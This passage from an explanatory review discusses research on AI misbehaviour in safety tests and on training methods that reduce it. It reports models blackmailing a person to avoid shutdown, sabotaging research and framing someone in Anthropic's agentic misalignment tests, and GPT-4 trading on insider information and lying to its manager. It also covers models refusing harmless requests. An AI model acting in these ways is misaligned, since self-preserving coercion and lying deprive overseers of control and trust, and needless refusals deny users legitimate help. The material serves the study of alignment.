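Anthropic's "agentic misalignment" tests have clearer right answers. In one, the model manages email at a fictional organisation, learns that it is about to be shut down, and finds evidence that the person responsible for the shutdown is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes used the affair to blackmail that person.

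Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think the model read the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and did what AI systems do in such stories. Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 had mostly used ordinary chats, where the model has no tools and takes no actions. In a situation unlike those chats, the model seems to have fallen back on its earlier training text, which includes a lot of science fiction. As with an altered riddle, the model responded to a familiar pattern, but here the pattern is a whole type of story, and the model has not necessarily missed any detail. In the paper's sample of its reasoning, the model acknowledges that its plan could count as blackmail and goes ahead anyway.

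Two results support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if it were playing a character. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misconduct, although the stories were not about blackmail. Neither result is conclusive, because safety training could simply have become tied to the name Claude, and the stories may have taught good behaviour without changing how the model interpreted the test.

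The researchers then compared several kinds of training data for Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows the average misconduct rate across three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misconduct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra data | 0 | 22 |
| Close copies of the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15 |
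| Close copies, with responses that explain the model's values | about 30 million | about 3 |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1 |
| Advice to users facing their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1 |

Training on close copies helped surprisingly little, even though the model behaved well in every example. This is probably because Claude had written the examples itself and already behaved well 78% of the time. The researchers had only removed the examples in which it misbehaved, so most of the rest would have taught it little. To get better examples, they added instructions to the system prompt on matters such as honesty and respect for rules, collected the responses, and removed the instructions before training. The actions in the new examples were no better, but the responses were more likely to discuss why the bad option was wrong.

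The advice examples are much less like the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it. Claude drafted each response and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no training. The benefit therefore depended on advice that applied the constitution's principles carefully.

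The advice examples also gave the best overall result on a broader automated assessment of misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on close copies, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. Those models differ from it in other ways too, so the controlled comparison is better evidence. Training on examples close to a test can remove the failure that the test detects but leave related failures in place. O'Brien and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a model on some altered arithmetic rules and tested it on a different one.

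This is a company's study of its own models, mostly with its own tests. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers may get different results, and that they do not fully understand why some of the methods work. The experiments also lack a variant that would show whether the model reads each case more carefully. For example, the person having the affair in the blackmail scenario could ask the model to forward the emails that reveal it. A model that had learned why blackmail is wrong should treat this request differently from blackmail, while one that had learned to avoid anything to do with the affair would refuse.

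The same idea might help in the transfusion case. Doctors may sometimes override a refusal because a child would otherwise die, and a model that has learned this reason can infer that it does not apply when the parents agree. Peng and colleagues had some success with a similar approach in mathematics, teaching theorems along with the conditions under which they hold. Nobody seems to have tried it on altered medical dilemmas.

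### Teaching the reasons first

A developer can also teach a model principles before showing it any examples of good behaviour. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this during midtraining, a stage between a model's first, general training and its later fine-tuning. They trained models on documents that discuss a "model spec", a description of how the model should behave and why.

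In one experiment, two copies of Llama 3.1 8B were first trained on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's attributed them to a liking for American things. Both copies were then trained on the same examples of the preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The examples fitted both explanations, and the documents determined which one each model learned. Altered riddles involve a similar ambiguity, because the original riddles fit both "work out the answer" and "repeat the usual answer".

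Li and colleagues then used the agentic misalignment tests to evaluate midtraining on two open models. After midtraining, they fine-tuned the models on short conversations that followed the spec. The table compares this with skipping midtraining and fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning.

| Model | Misconduct before (%) | Fine-tuning with reasoning (%) | Midtraining, then fine-tuning (%) |
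|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 | 48 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54 | 14 | 7 |

Neither midtraining nor fine-tuning alone came close to these results. The advantage of combining them may shrink with more data, though. With up to 80,000 fine-tuning examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without midtraining, and both versions misbehaved too rarely for the test to distinguish them. The spec also directly discussed self-preservation, including why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, so the subject was not new to the models, although they had to apply this advice in an unfamiliar setting.

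The researchers also compared three specs with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added reasons for them, and one added more detailed rules of about the same length as the reasons. Both additions reduced misconduct, but reasons worked better against one error, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, this error fell from 20% with only the rules to 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with reasons.

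OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports less favourable results. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing to behave well, and another on the same number about AIs choosing to behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then had extensive training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning. The first copy gave better answers than the second to multiple-choice questions much like the documents. In more realistic chats the two usually scored about the same, and on tasks where the model acted as an agent, all three had similar averages. In some tests, the copy trained on bad behaviour behaved better.

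The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. OpenAI's documents described what fictional AIs did and gave some of the reasons, but they did not teach the model a spec of its own. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, whereas Li and colleagues' midtraining worked well only when combined with fine-tuning on good behaviour. OpenAI's result therefore does not contradict theirs, but it is evidence against the idea that training on documents about good AIs is enough.

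OpenAI's finding is harder to reconcile with *Teaching Claude Why*, in which training on fictional stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, with only general fine-tuning afterwards. The benefit also survived reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to technical problems. A fair comparison would put both sets of documents through the same later training.

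### Has a published safety test become a familiar story?

Safety researchers often publish the scenarios they use, and later models may be trained on them. In one, by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues, the model trades shares for a struggling company and receives a secret tip about a merger. The right response is not to trade on the tip, but GPT-4 sometimes did and then lied to its manager about why.

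Researchers later wrote 200 rewordings of this scenario, some much shorter or longer than the original, and ran each 100 times on a range of models. Claude Sonnet 4 never broke the rule. Llama 3.3 broke it more than 85% of the time with the published wording, but only 1% of the time with much shorter versions. Qwen 3 broke it 0% of the time with much shorter versions and about 30% of the time with slightly shorter ones. The researchers think these models had learned the published text, so its wording now triggers the misconduct the original paper described.

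This could happen in the way Kutasov and colleagues suggest for science fiction, since a model that has read the paper has read a story in which the AI trades illegally. But the evidence is weak. Violations also rose with rewordings of about the same length as the original, so length may matter more than the exact words. A much shorter version may leave out some of the pressure to trade illegally, even if it keeps the basic facts.

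Two other results don't fit this explanation well. In an earlier experiment, the same group changed the company's name in the scenario. Llama 3.3 broke the rule 77% of the time with the original name, 43% with "Meridian Partners" and 88% with "Phoenix Asset Management". If the memorised text were the trigger, the original name should have produced the highest rate. Claude 3 Haiku also broke the rule most often when the wording was close to the published version, but its training data ended in August 2023, three months before the scenario appeared. Something else about the wording or length must be responsible, at least for that model.

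The memorisation check that Fascendini and colleagues used on riddles would help here. If Llama 3.3 could not continue the scenario from its opening words, memorisation would be a much less likely explanation, though a model can also learn from a text without being able to recite it. Whatever the cause, a single wording is a poor test of safety, since Llama 3.3 looked safe in the short versions but broke the law nearly every time in the published one.

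### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training can also cause the opposite error, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it contains alarming words. A programmer who asks how to kill a process only wants to stop a program. The word "kill" makes a refusal more likely, just as the rest of the surgeon riddle makes the answer "his mother" more likely.

Counterfactual data augmentation could be applied here by training on matched pairs of safe and unsafe requests, such as how to kill a process and how to kill a neighbour. The nearest evidence in the studies above is Bae and colleagues' test on sexist language. Matched human edits worked well there, but RoBERTa only classified short texts into two groups. A chatbot also has to decide how much help to give, and the same request may be harmless from one person and dangerous from another.

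The weakness that Joshi and He found in narrow edits would apply here too. If every pair changes only the object of the verb, a model may learn to check the object and ignore everything else, including who is asking and why. The pairs would also need to vary the purpose, the setting and the instructions. Kutasov and colleagues did something similar in reinforcement learning. They kept the harmful requests the same but varied the system prompts more, sometimes including a situation that seemed to justify helping. This made misconduct fall faster on their tests. They do not report whether it changed how often the model refused harmless requests.

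Results from Tennant and colleagues give some reason to check whether they do. In dilemmas that an AI agent might face, Claude Opus 4.6 still responded to new reasons against an action, but new reasons in favour of the action shifted its judgement by only 0.15 on average. In everyday dilemmas, its judgement shifted by up to 0.4 in both directions. The weaker response to reasons in favour may be sensible caution, since the agent dilemmas involve higher risks and some of the new reasons may have been weak. It may also mean that the model defaulted to refusing and gave too little weight to facts that made the action acceptable.

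A test made up only of harmful requests cannot distinguish these, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. A version of the selectivity score from the car-wash experiments would work better, because it would also penalize refusals of matching harmless requests. But that score treats the two errors as equally bad, which is clearly wrong for some subjects. Refusing to explain how to stop a program wastes a few minutes, while helping someone make a weapon could kill people. A developer would have to decide how many mistaken refusals to accept to prevent one dangerous answer, and the acceptable number will be much higher for questions about biological viruses than for questions about software.
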